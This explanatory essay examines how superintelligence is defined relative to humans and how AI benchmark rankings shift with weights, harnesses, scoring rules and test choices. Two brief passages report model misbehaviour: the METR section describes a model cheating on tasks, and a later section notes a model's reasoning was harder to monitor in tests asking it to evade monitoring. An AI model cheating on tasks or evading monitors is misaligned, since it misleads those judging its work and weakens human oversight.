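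C-test ONE also leaves out the situation that is most dangerous according to the theory. Its problems are passive, which both *Tests of Machine Intelligence* and Legg and Veness criticized in the original C-test. A model that gives a wrong answer goes on to the next item, so nothing in the test resembles Leike and Hutter's hell. The agents in the 2011 test did have to act, but on machines that differed only in small ways. Hernández-Orallo suggests small games as a next step, with difficulty measured by the shortest description of a successful strategy rather than of the game.

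## Do definitions of superintelligence by comparison with humans avoid the choice?

Most people who talk about superintelligence mean a machine that is much better than people at nearly everything, not the best possible agent. They can say so without mentioning a prior, a reference machine or an abstraction layer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition of this kind in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest".

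### The wordings in use

The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Suleyman's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) sets the threshold far beyond human performance at all tasks, without exception. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* compares the powerful AI he expects with a Nobel Prize winner across "most relevant fields".

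Differences like these matter more in a law. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) quotes them using a different wording, which requires the AI to exceed humans "across most domains". A system that only equalled humans at everything would meet the first definition but not the second. Both versions also cover any AI capable of disempowering humanity, however badly it does at other things. That part needs no list of tasks or weights, but it defines a danger rather than a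 level of intelligence.

In official American usage, "super intelligence" no longer implies any comparison with humans. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The passages quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* and in the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) don't define the term, and the accord's safeguards are for companies that train and deploy "frontier models". On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter explain that for now the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one, so it also applies to systems that are far from superhuman. The order gave the president's science adviser until late November to propose a new definition, which only Congress could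 write into law.

### Why beating humans at everything needs no weights

Suppose a system scores higher than humans on every task in a list, a relation called dominance. Its lead in a weighted average is the sum of its leads on the separate tasks, each multiplied by that task's weight. All these leads are positive, so the system is ahead whatever the weights are. But if it is behind on even one task, someone who gives that task enough weight can put humans ahead.

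Dominance also makes it unnecessary to convert different kinds of performance into one unit. To find out whether a machine is better than people at both chess and diagnosis, we don't have to decide how many won games are worth one correct diagnosis. (We do need a standard for each task if the machine has to be "greatly" or "significantly" better.)

In the table, system P dominates human experts on a list of five tasks, and system Q has one exception. The scores are invented.

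| Task | Human experts | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Diagnosing illnesses | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Writing software | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Negotiating contracts | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Running a kindergarten class | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

P ranks above the experts under any weights. With equal weights, Q also ranks above them, by 0.74 to 0.67. But if the kindergarten class counts twice as much as each of the other tasks, the experts rank above Q, by 0.69 to 0.67.

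Words like "virtually all" allow a few exceptions. Q beats the experts at four tasks out of five, or 80 percent. But counting tasks gives every task the same weight, and the count depends on how we divide up the work. If we split software into twenty programming languages and Q wins in all of them, it beats the experts at 23 tasks out of 24, or 96 percent. If we instead split the kindergarten class into keeping order, comforting children and teaching songs, and Q loses at all three, it wins only four out of seven, or 57 percent. Whether Q counts as superintelligent can therefore depend on who writes the list.

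A definition that allows no exceptions avoids this problem, but a system can very easily fail it. Most people are better than any machine at guessing what their sister would like for her birthday, because they know her. If the list contained every computable environment, no system could dominate humans unless it always acted as they do, because some environment would reward the human's choice and punish the system's. Every policy is Pareto optimal for the same reason. A comparison with humans is useful only because people leave such environments off the list, as Bostrom does with the words "of interest".

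Genewein and colleagues consider limiting the Legg–Hutter measure in a similar way, to tasks of current and future human interest. They suggest either excluding all other tasks or making them less probable. The first option requires a list of tasks, and the second requires weights for them. They also note that excluding tasks would invalidate many of the optimality guarantees for AIXI.

### Which humans, and with what help?

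The table compares the systems with experts. If a firm of specialist lawyers scored 0.85 at negotiating contracts, P would no longer dominate humans, because it scores only 0.80. An average adult might score 0.3, and even a mediocre system would score higher than that.

Comparing a system with "all humans" can mean comparing it with each person across all tasks, or with the best person at each task. Imagine 1,000 people and 1,000 tasks, where each person is the world's best at a different task and a machine comes second at every task. The machine outperforms each person on 999 tasks, so it is better than any one of them at essentially everything, but there is no task on which it outperforms everybody. The wording of the *Statement on Superintelligence* fits both readings, and this machine meets the definition on the first and fails completely on the second.

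Genewein and colleagues place a system that performs at, but not above, expert level across a broad set of tasks between human-level AI and superintelligence. They require a superintelligence to outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The groups they have in mind are tens of thousands of well-coordinated people who work on a single problem for ten years, and they add that the system should need perhaps a tenth of the time.

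These imaginary experts may use only the technology and textbooks of 2010. Genewein and colleagues set a date because better tools make people more capable, so the human standard would otherwise keep rising. With no limit on tools, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then giving it the task. A fixed date solves this, and anyone who disagrees with 2010 can propose another year. But fixing the date also means nobody can run the comparison. A tester would have to estimate what ten thousand scientists could have achieved between 2010 and 2020 on a problem they never worked on together.

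They also discuss a definition that needs no date, under which a system is superintelligent if it does virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of humans helping. They decide against it, partly because it may be a much higher standard and partly because readers might conclude that humans would be obsolete, when people would still be needed to direct the system towards results they find worthwhile. This definition would also require weighting the tasks. Human help might improve the system's kindergarten classes and slow down its theorem proving, and whether its results with and without help are "virtually identical" overall depends on how much each task counts.

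### A fixed profile of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers a more detailed comparison with humans. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists developed by analysing more than a century of test results. Each of ten domains is worth 10 points, and a system with 100 points is an AGI. The table gives the paper's scores for two OpenAI models, one from 2023 and one from 2025.

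| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the domains equally to prioritize breadth, but two of their conclusions would hold under any other weights. GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in every domain and higher in seven, so no weighting can put GPT-4 ahead. Neither model is an AGI, because that requires full marks in every domain.

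The 57 percent figure depends on the weights. If long-term memory storage counted for 30 points and the other nine domains shared the remaining 70 equally, GPT-5 would score 44 percent. If we left memory storage out, it would score 63 percent. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to equal weights because a system that scored 90 percent on speed and nothing on memory storage would still get 9 points for speed. He doubts that a system unable to retain anything new could be generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues wouldn't call such a system an AGI either, so his objection applies to partial scores, not to the definition.

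The choice of average also matters. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as adequate ability in every domain, and compares models under a range of averages. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten domain scores and takes the tenth root, gives both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a total of zero because both score zero for memory storage. Using it removes the thirty-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 without changing any domain score.

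The list of domains was also a choice. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), an influential version of the psychological theory has 16 broad abilities, including smell and touch, and Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones. They explain that they want to measure the mind, not its sensors or limbs. This is reasonable for a definition of cognition, but a system could score 100 percent without being able to change a nappy or repair a pipe. If six physical domains counted equally with the other ten and GPT-5 scored zero in them, its total would fall from 57 to 36 percent.

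*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates this approach highly for saying exactly which humans it refers to, but notes that the definition leaves open whether a system may rely on a person to prompt it. Some systems can solve a problem when a person sets it out for them but wouldn't have taken it on by themselves, so their scores could depend on whether prompting is allowed.

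The scale also stops at the level of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude the combined knowledge of all educated people, so a score of 100 percent doesn't show whether a system is superintelligent by Bostrom's definition. To find out, testers would have to extend the scale in each domain and decide how far above the human level is enough.

### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

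All of these definitions describe what a system can do, regardless of how it came to do it. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is a poor guide to intelligence, because developers can produce skill at almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) quotes his alternative, which measures a system's "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a stated scope of tasks. A system gets more credit for a skill if the task differs from what it has practised, and less if it started with a lot of relevant knowledge (its priors) or needed a lot of experience.

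Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a game that is equally new to both. The first started with 20 units of relevant knowledge and gained 30 more from practice, while the second started with 10 and needed 90 more. In simplified form, Chollet's measure divides skill and novelty by prior knowledge plus experience, so the first system is twice as efficient because it used 50 units rather than 100. A test of skill alone would give both systems the same score.

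The full formula averages over the tasks in the scope and weights each one. Chollet measures knowledge and experience by program length, so these measurements depend on a reference machine. He doesn't claim to have removed these choices. He thinks testers should state their scope and the priors they assume, and that both should be human.

One of his reasons is fairness. A test that assumes knowledge only some of the systems have measures which ones have it. Chollet therefore wants tests to rely on a short list of priors that psychologists believe people are born with or acquire very early. These include the ideas that objects persist and that some things act on goals, and the ability to count and compare shapes. In his ARC puzzles, the origin of the ARC-AGI tests, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second.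 His other reason is that a measure needs some scope, and we understand and care about the human one. Goldfeder and colleagues report that he calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense".

The result is a relative standard whose terms are set out in advance, which is better than leaving them unstated. But it measures something different from what Bostrom describes. A system that needed the equivalent of a thousand lifetimes of reading might still outperform every expert in every field, which would make it superintelligent by Bostrom's definition but a poor learner by Chollet's. Genewein and colleagues make a similar distinction when they say that AIXI, which is a learning algorithm, should be compared with a language model's design and training method, not with the trained model.

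### The dispute over human generality

Chollet's phrase "in a limited sense" leaves room for disagreement about how limited humans are. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue that human intelligence isn't general at all. Evolution fitted people for survival in the physical world, and they seem general to themselves because they can't see what they are missing. Walking feels easy and chess feels hard, yet chess has proved much easier for computers. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but ordinary programs beat him, so Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards and not objectively. (Their own verdict is relative too, since they reach it by comparing him with computers.)

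Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied to LeCun on X in December 2025. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, he accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and called brains "extremely general". He meant that a brain, like a Turing machine, could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, which they doubt, real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can represent only a minute fraction of all possible functions. The fraction is certainly minute. A typical rule that gives a yes or no for every combination of answers to 100 yes-or-no questions takes 2^100 bits, about 10^30, to write out, which is far more than all the world's computers can store. But this limits machines as much as people, and nearly all of those rules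 are patternless. Calling the human share tiny assumes that every rule counts equally, as the no-free-lunch theorem does. If simple rules counted for more, the human share could be large, and its size would depend on the reference machine.

Hassabis therefore measures generality by what a brain could learn without limits, while LeCun's group measures it by what a brain can handle within limits. Each position has an awkward consequence for anyone who defines superintelligence by comparison with humans.

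If humans are narrow specialists, a system that beats them at everything they do is better at only a small and unusual set of tasks. It might do badly at most of what a machine could usefully do. Another system might solve important problems that no human can attempt, and still fail to qualify as superintelligent because it did ordinary human tasks badly. The comparison would remain valid, since a system can beat humans at every task in a set even if the set is narrow, but we would learn less from it about intelligence as such.

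If Hassabis is right, a superintelligence couldn't learn anything that humans couldn't also learn given unlimited time. It could only learn faster, or with less memory or data. The comparison with humans then means nothing until someone sets limits on these resources. For example, a task that people can learn in ten years may be out of reach if the limit is one year.

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace the goal of generality with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, their term for AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to tasks outside the human domain that have "utility". They expect specialists to win, because a system with limited resources that tries both to predict protein structures and to fold laundry is unlikely to match the best specialist at either. But a collection of specialists could do both if a program sent each task to the right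 one, so whether specialization rules out a superintelligence depends on what counts as a single system. Genewein and colleagues allow a single system to consist of millions of instances.

The proposal still uses humans as the standard for tasks that humans can do. For everything else it relies on utility, which Goldfeder and colleagues don't define, though they mention economic value and agreement within society as candidates. They propose to measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks, but which system learns faster can depend on the task. Suppose one system learns to fold proteins in 2 days and laundry in 20, while another takes 10 days to learn protein folding and 5 to learn laundry. The second has the lower total, 15 days against 22. If protein folding is given three times the weight, the first has the lower weighted total, 26 against 35.

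## When is it true that one AI system is better than another?

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also lists scores for Astra and five other models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of many tests, and Astra comes fourth. Within days, Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the index, replaced several of the tests, and Astra then tied for first.

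Both results are correct for the tests that produced them. The ranking of today's AI systems depends on the same kinds of choices as the ranking of agents in the theory, but the systems' scores are public, so we can calculate how much some of those choices affect the ranking.

### How much weight reverses the order

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of difficult academic questions written by specialists. When models may use tools, OpenAI reports 63.6 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 57.2 percent for its own GPT-6 Astra. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out by playing, and the score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reports the opposite order, with 30.16 percent for Opus 5 (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026) and 62.7 percent for Astra (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

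Opus 5 leads by 6.4 points on the exam and trails by 32.54 on the games. If the exam has weight w and the games have weight 1 − w, Opus 5 has the higher average only if 6.4w is more than 32.54(1 − w), which requires w to be over about 0.836.

The settings don't quite match, though. ARC Prize had little time with Opus 5 and tested it on ARC-AGI-3 only at high reasoning effort, a setting that affects how much a model thinks before it acts. Astra's 62.7 percent came at maximum effort. At high effort it scored 54.8 percent, which lowers the threshold to 79 percent. With another harness, Astra scored 99.9 percent, which would raise the threshold to 92 percent. For the exam, OpenAI uses each model's best score at any effort and doesn't explain how it obtained the Claude figures. Still, all three thresholds are high, so averaging the raw percentages with roughly equal weights puts Astra first.

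But averaging raw percentages is also a choice. A common alternative is to rescale each test so that the worst model in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1. The four models OpenAI lists on the exam scored from 57.2 to 65.0 percent, so Opus 5's lead over Astra covers 82 percent of the range. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent. The range from Sol to Astra is 54.9 points, and Astra's lead over Opus 5 covers 59 percent of it. After rescaling, Opus 5 wins even if the exam gets only 42 percent of the weight. With equal weights, Astra wins by 60 to 47 on the raw percentages, while Opus 5 wins by 0.61 to 0.50 on the rescaled scores.

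Adding a weak model can reverse the result again. If it scores 5 percent on the exam and the same as Sol on the games, the exam's range grows to 60 points. Opus 5's lead then covers only 11 percent of that range, and the threshold rises to 85 percent.

A test's influence thus depends on both its official weight and how far apart the scores are. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all six models in OpenAI's table score between 92.6 and 96.0 percent. If that test had 10 percent of the weight, it could separate two of these models by at most 0.34 points in the average. A test with the same weight and a spread of 50 points could separate them by up to 5 points.

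### Same models, different tests

The table shows how six models scored on two versions of the Artificial Analysis index. Version 4.1.1 was in use when Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September 2026, and version 4.3 replaced it a few days later.

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 50 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 | 48 |
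| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 |

(The figure of 62 for Muse Spark comes from Artificial Analysis, and the others for version 4.1.1 from OpenAI.)

When the tests changed, Muse Spark went from about a point ahead of Astra to five points behind, and Opus 5 went from two points ahead to two behind. The five models other than Astra kept their order among themselves, so the change affected only how they ranked against Astra.

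Artificial Analysis made the change over two versions. Version 4.2 added AA-Briefcase, a set of long office projects, and GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about long documents. It dropped GPQA Diamond because the leading models had almost nothing left to gain on it. Version 4.3 added a harder edition of Terminal-Bench, which tests work done by typing commands to a computer, and replaced a banking test with AutomationBench-AA, which simulates routine work across several business applications. Astra leads Sol by 19.2 points on the new Terminal-Bench. The test has a weight of 10 percent, so it accounts for 1.9 of the six points between the two models on version 4.3.

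Version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched on 27 October, changed more. New or revised tests make up 65 percent of its weight. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3*, which lists tests from version 5, gives the Meta model a score of 37. Astra's margin over Muse Spark has therefore gone from about minus one to five, then twenty points.

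Artificial Analysis has good reasons for replacing tests. A test that every leading model passes can't show which is better, and developers can train a model on public questions, which raises its score without making it more useful. The share of the index based on private questions or answers rose from 40 percent in version 4.2 to 60 percent in version 5. But these reasons don't determine which new tests to add. One of the tests added in version 5, Terminal-Bench-Science, has 15 percent of the weight. By OpenAI's figures, Astra scores 64.6 on that test and Opus 5 scores 30.0, a difference that would add more than five points to Astra's score relative to Opus 5's on the index.

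The way a test's scores are converted to the index's scale can also act as a hidden weight. Artificial Analysis scores AA-Briefcase with Elo ratings, which come from comparing pairs of answers. To fit them into the index, it subtracts 500 from each rating and divides the result by 2,000. A lead of 100 Elo points becomes 5 percentage points on the test and, at a weight of 15 percent, 0.75 points on the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double that lead to 1.5 points without changing the published weight.

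The index has changed leaders again since then. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October and said it ranked first with 59, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*. Claude Fable 5.2 later overtook it with 65, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports. A small change in the weights given to each test could erase Carbon's one-point lead over Opus 5.5. If Carbon were 10 points ahead on one test and 10 behind on another, moving 5 percent of the total weight from the first to the second would be enough.

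### The harness as part of the system

ARC Prize published two scores together for the same Astra model on the same ARC-AGI-3 games, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, each from a different harness. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations to make room for more. The table gives the score and the total cost, to the nearest thousand dollars, for four effort levels.

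| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,000 | 98.6%, $17,000 |
| High | 54.8%, $41,000 | 99.9%, $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,000 | 98.0%, $21,000 |
| None | 35.2%, $50,000 | 96.7%, $23,000 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the second harness with no reasoning effort than in the first with maximum effort. The best run was also cheaper than any run in the Standard harness.

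OpenAI had complained in July about the official harness, which discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest moves once the record became too long, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes turning on two settings that prevent this. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI argues that tests should have these settings on because people use its models that way.

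ARC Prize wants every model to use the same simple interface, both to make comparisons between companies fair and because it thinks a future general intelligence should be able to cope with it. But an identical interface can still favor one model over another. If one model learned during training to rely on its earlier reasoning and another didn't, removing that reasoning handicaps the first more, much as a test with lights handicaps a rat that learns by smell. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the dispute is partly about whether ARC Prize ran Sol through an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had.

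The 99.9 percent score is more relevant to a customer who will use Astra in OpenAI's own products, while the 62.7 percent score is more useful to a researcher who wants to know how well models manage without such help. ARC Prize now reports both scores, with labels.

Comparing scores from different harnesses makes no sense. TNW says that many people, and its own coverage, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8. OpenAI's table has both figures in one row, with a footnote about Astra's harness. Astra leads by 92 points in that comparison, but by 55 when both models use the Standard harness. Astra is far ahead either way, but mixing harnesses could easily reverse the order of models with closer scores.

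### What counts as success

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated attempts in which the model cheated.

An evaluator can count a cheating attempt as a failure, leave it out or accept it as a success, and each choice gives a higher success rate than the one before. A rival with an estimate of 40 hours would be well ahead of Sol if we used METR's lowest estimate for Sol, and well behind if we used either of the other two. Cheating should count as failure for an employer who wants work done in the intended way, but someone studying how far a model could get by any available means might reasonably count it as success. The higher estimates are rough in any case, because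 METR has few tasks that take people that long.

AutomationBench-AA shows a milder version of the problem. Artificial Analysis gives partial credit for each objective a model completes, but no credit for a task if the model does something it was supposed to avoid. On this score, Astra and xAI's Grok 4.6 are nearly tied, at 68.5 and 66.7 percent. If only fully completed tasks count, Astra scores 41.6 percent, and the nearest rival that Artificial Analysis mentions, Claude Fable 5.1, scores 32.1. A company that would have to redo any half-finished task should prefer the second score.

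Even the human score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on the scoring rule. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games. OpenAI estimates from the records of play that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public games. Both figures can be right, because each game can have people who solve it even if most people don't play every game efficiently. Sol's 38.3 percent was below both figures, but a model that scored 60 percent would be above the average tester and well below 100 percent.

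Some tests also need judges. AA-Briefcase grades answers with panels of three AI models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to reduce the effect of a model preferring answers from its own family. This should stop any one of the three companies from benefiting much more than the others. But if models do have this preference, Meta and xAI could still be at a disadvantage, because they have no model on the panel.

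### Tests as voters

We can avoid choosing a common scale by counting only which model wins each test. The tests are then like voters and the models like candidates, just as environments were the voters in Alexander's comparison of agents. Three tests in OpenAI's table show how this can go wrong.

| Test | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 65.0 | 63.6 | 57.2 |
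| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 55.8 | 52.6 | 57.9 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 50.9 | 53.4 | 53.3 |
| Average | 57.2 | 56.5 | 56.1 |

Fable 5.1 beats Opus 5 on two of the three tests, Opus 5 beats Astra on two, and Astra beats Fable 5.1 on two, so majority voting gives no order. Opus 5's lead of 0.1 points on FrontierCode, a programming test, is too small to mean anything, but it counts as a full vote. By Arrow's theorem, any reasonable rule that avoids such cycles and uses only the order on each test must either rank the models by one test alone or let a third model's results affect how two others are ranked.

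The average in the last row gives a consistent order, with Fable 5.1 first. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to it, because an average also uses the size of each lead. But averaging treats one point on the exam as equal to one point on the programming test, and nothing in the scores justifies that. Rescaling tests by their best and worst scores changes how much a point on each test counts, and which of two models ranks higher can then depend on a third model, as it did with the weak model above.

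In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt (2024) examined seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. For each one, they measured how differently its tests ranked the models and how much the overall ranking could shift after an irrelevant change, such as adding other models. The benchmarks whose tests ranked the models most differently also had the least stable overall rankings.

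If all the tests in an index rank the systems the same way, the ranking is stable, but one test would have been enough. Tests that measure different abilities give more information, but they also make the overall ranking depend more on how the designer combines them.

Unpublished results can also make a ranking misleading. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. Some developers could test many versions in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each get a rating with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 20 points too high. A developer that tests 27 versions therefore has an advantage over one that tests a single version, even if neither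 model is better.

A developer also decides which tests to put in an announcement. OpenAI's table has scores for both Astra and Sol in 38 rows, and Astra does better in every one. On that list, we can say Astra is better than Sol without deciding how much weight each test deserves. But OpenAI also says in the text of the announcement that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that asked the model to evade monitoring. If the table included this result, Astra would no longer be ahead in every row, and someone who cared mostly about oversight could prefer Sol.

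### One factor behind many scores

Most comparisons are less delicate than these, because models that do well on one test usually do well on others. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that a single number for each model accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in open models' scores on a group of standard tests.

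If every test partly measures the same general capability, the weights matter much less. Suppose model X's general advantage over model Y is worth 20 points on every test, and each model's particular strengths and weaknesses shift that lead by at most 10 points either way. X then leads by 10 to 30 points on each test, and no weights can put Y ahead. If the general advantage is worth only 4 points, X's lead can be anywhere from −6 to 14, and the weights can determine which model ranks higher.

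The Epoch Capabilities Index, run by the research organization Epoch AI, is an attempt to measure this general capability. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025). Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. If the slope is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 73 percent, and one 10 points below it should score 27 percent. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores together. The formula depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

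The method is more practical than an average because models don't all need to take the same tests. If one model took only an old benchmark and another took only a new one, they can be compared through a third model that took both. A saturated benchmark also does little harm, because the formula accounts for how large differences in capability produce small differences in score near the top of the curve.

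The choice of benchmarks affects the result even though nobody has to assign each one a weight. If Epoch added ten more programming tests, the fitted capability would have to explain those scores too, so it would move closer to programming ability. The fitted capability can also reflect only what people have tested, so one derived from exams, programming and puzzle games may be a poor guide to how well a system would run a kindergarten class.

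The formula also assumes that the more capable of two models has a higher expected score on every benchmark. It therefore can't represent Opus 5's advantage on the exam and Astra's on the games as separate strengths, and has to treat at least one of them as error. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a pattern in some of these errors. After general capability, the next most important dimension distinguished Anthropic's models from others. For their general level, Anthropic's models did well at tasks that require acting over many steps and badly at mathematics and tasks with images.

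General capability separates models best when they are far apart. Studies that include very weak and very strong models find high correlations between tests partly because the strong models beat the weak ones at nearly everything. The leading models differ less in general capability, so their particular strengths matter more. The six models on both versions of the Artificial Analysis index are all close to the top, and the rank correlation between the two orders is only about 0.53. The rankings from C-test ONE agreed much better, but they included weaker models, and the choice of reference machine could still change which model came first.

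The OpenAI table fits this explanation. Astra beats Sol in all 38 rows where both have scores, and it beats Opus 5 in 19 of 23. Of the four rows Opus 5 wins, two are indices that combine other tests, and one is FrontierCode, where Opus 5 leads by 0.1 points. Astra's general advantage over Opus 5 may well be real, but it isn't large enough to put Astra ahead on every reasonable index.

### Stating the claim in full

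The budget can also change the ranking. Astra and Fable 5.1 both score 53 on version 4.3, but at maximum effort Astra costs $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 costs $7.63. At its low setting, Astra costs $0.82 and scores 46, behind Muse Spark at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis. With a limit of 50 cents per task, Astra is too expensive at every setting, and the open model GLM-5.3-Flash, which scores 42 for $0.25, beats GPT-5.6 Luna, which scores 38 for $0.18.

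One way to compare models on score and cost is to list every model that no other model beats on both. These models are called Pareto optimal. Pareto optimality was useless for comparing agents across all computable environments because every policy was Pareto optimal. When only score and cost are compared, however, it excludes most models, and readers can choose from the rest according to what they can afford.

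A claim should also include a margin, because repeated tests don't give identical scores. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 2.1 points in OpenAI's figures and by 7.1 in Artificial Analysis's. The test has 66 tasks, so each task is worth about 1.5 points. A two-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better at this kind of work, let alone in general.

The claim that Astra is better than Muse Spark 1.3 is defensible if it means that Astra scored 53 and Muse Spark 48 on version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, under that version's weighting, with both models at maximum effort in Artificial Analysis's harness and no limit on cost. This remains true whatever happens in later versions, and it is compatible with the claim that Muse Spark was a point ahead on version 4.1.1.

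When the individual scores are available, the speaker can also say how much the weights would have to change to reverse the result. Opus 5 comes out ahead of Astra if the exam gets more than 84 percent of the weight and the games get the rest, or more than 79 percent with both models at high effort on the games. A reader who thinks academic questions matter ten times as much as puzzle games gives the exam 91 percent of the weight, and can conclude from the same scores that Opus 5 is better.
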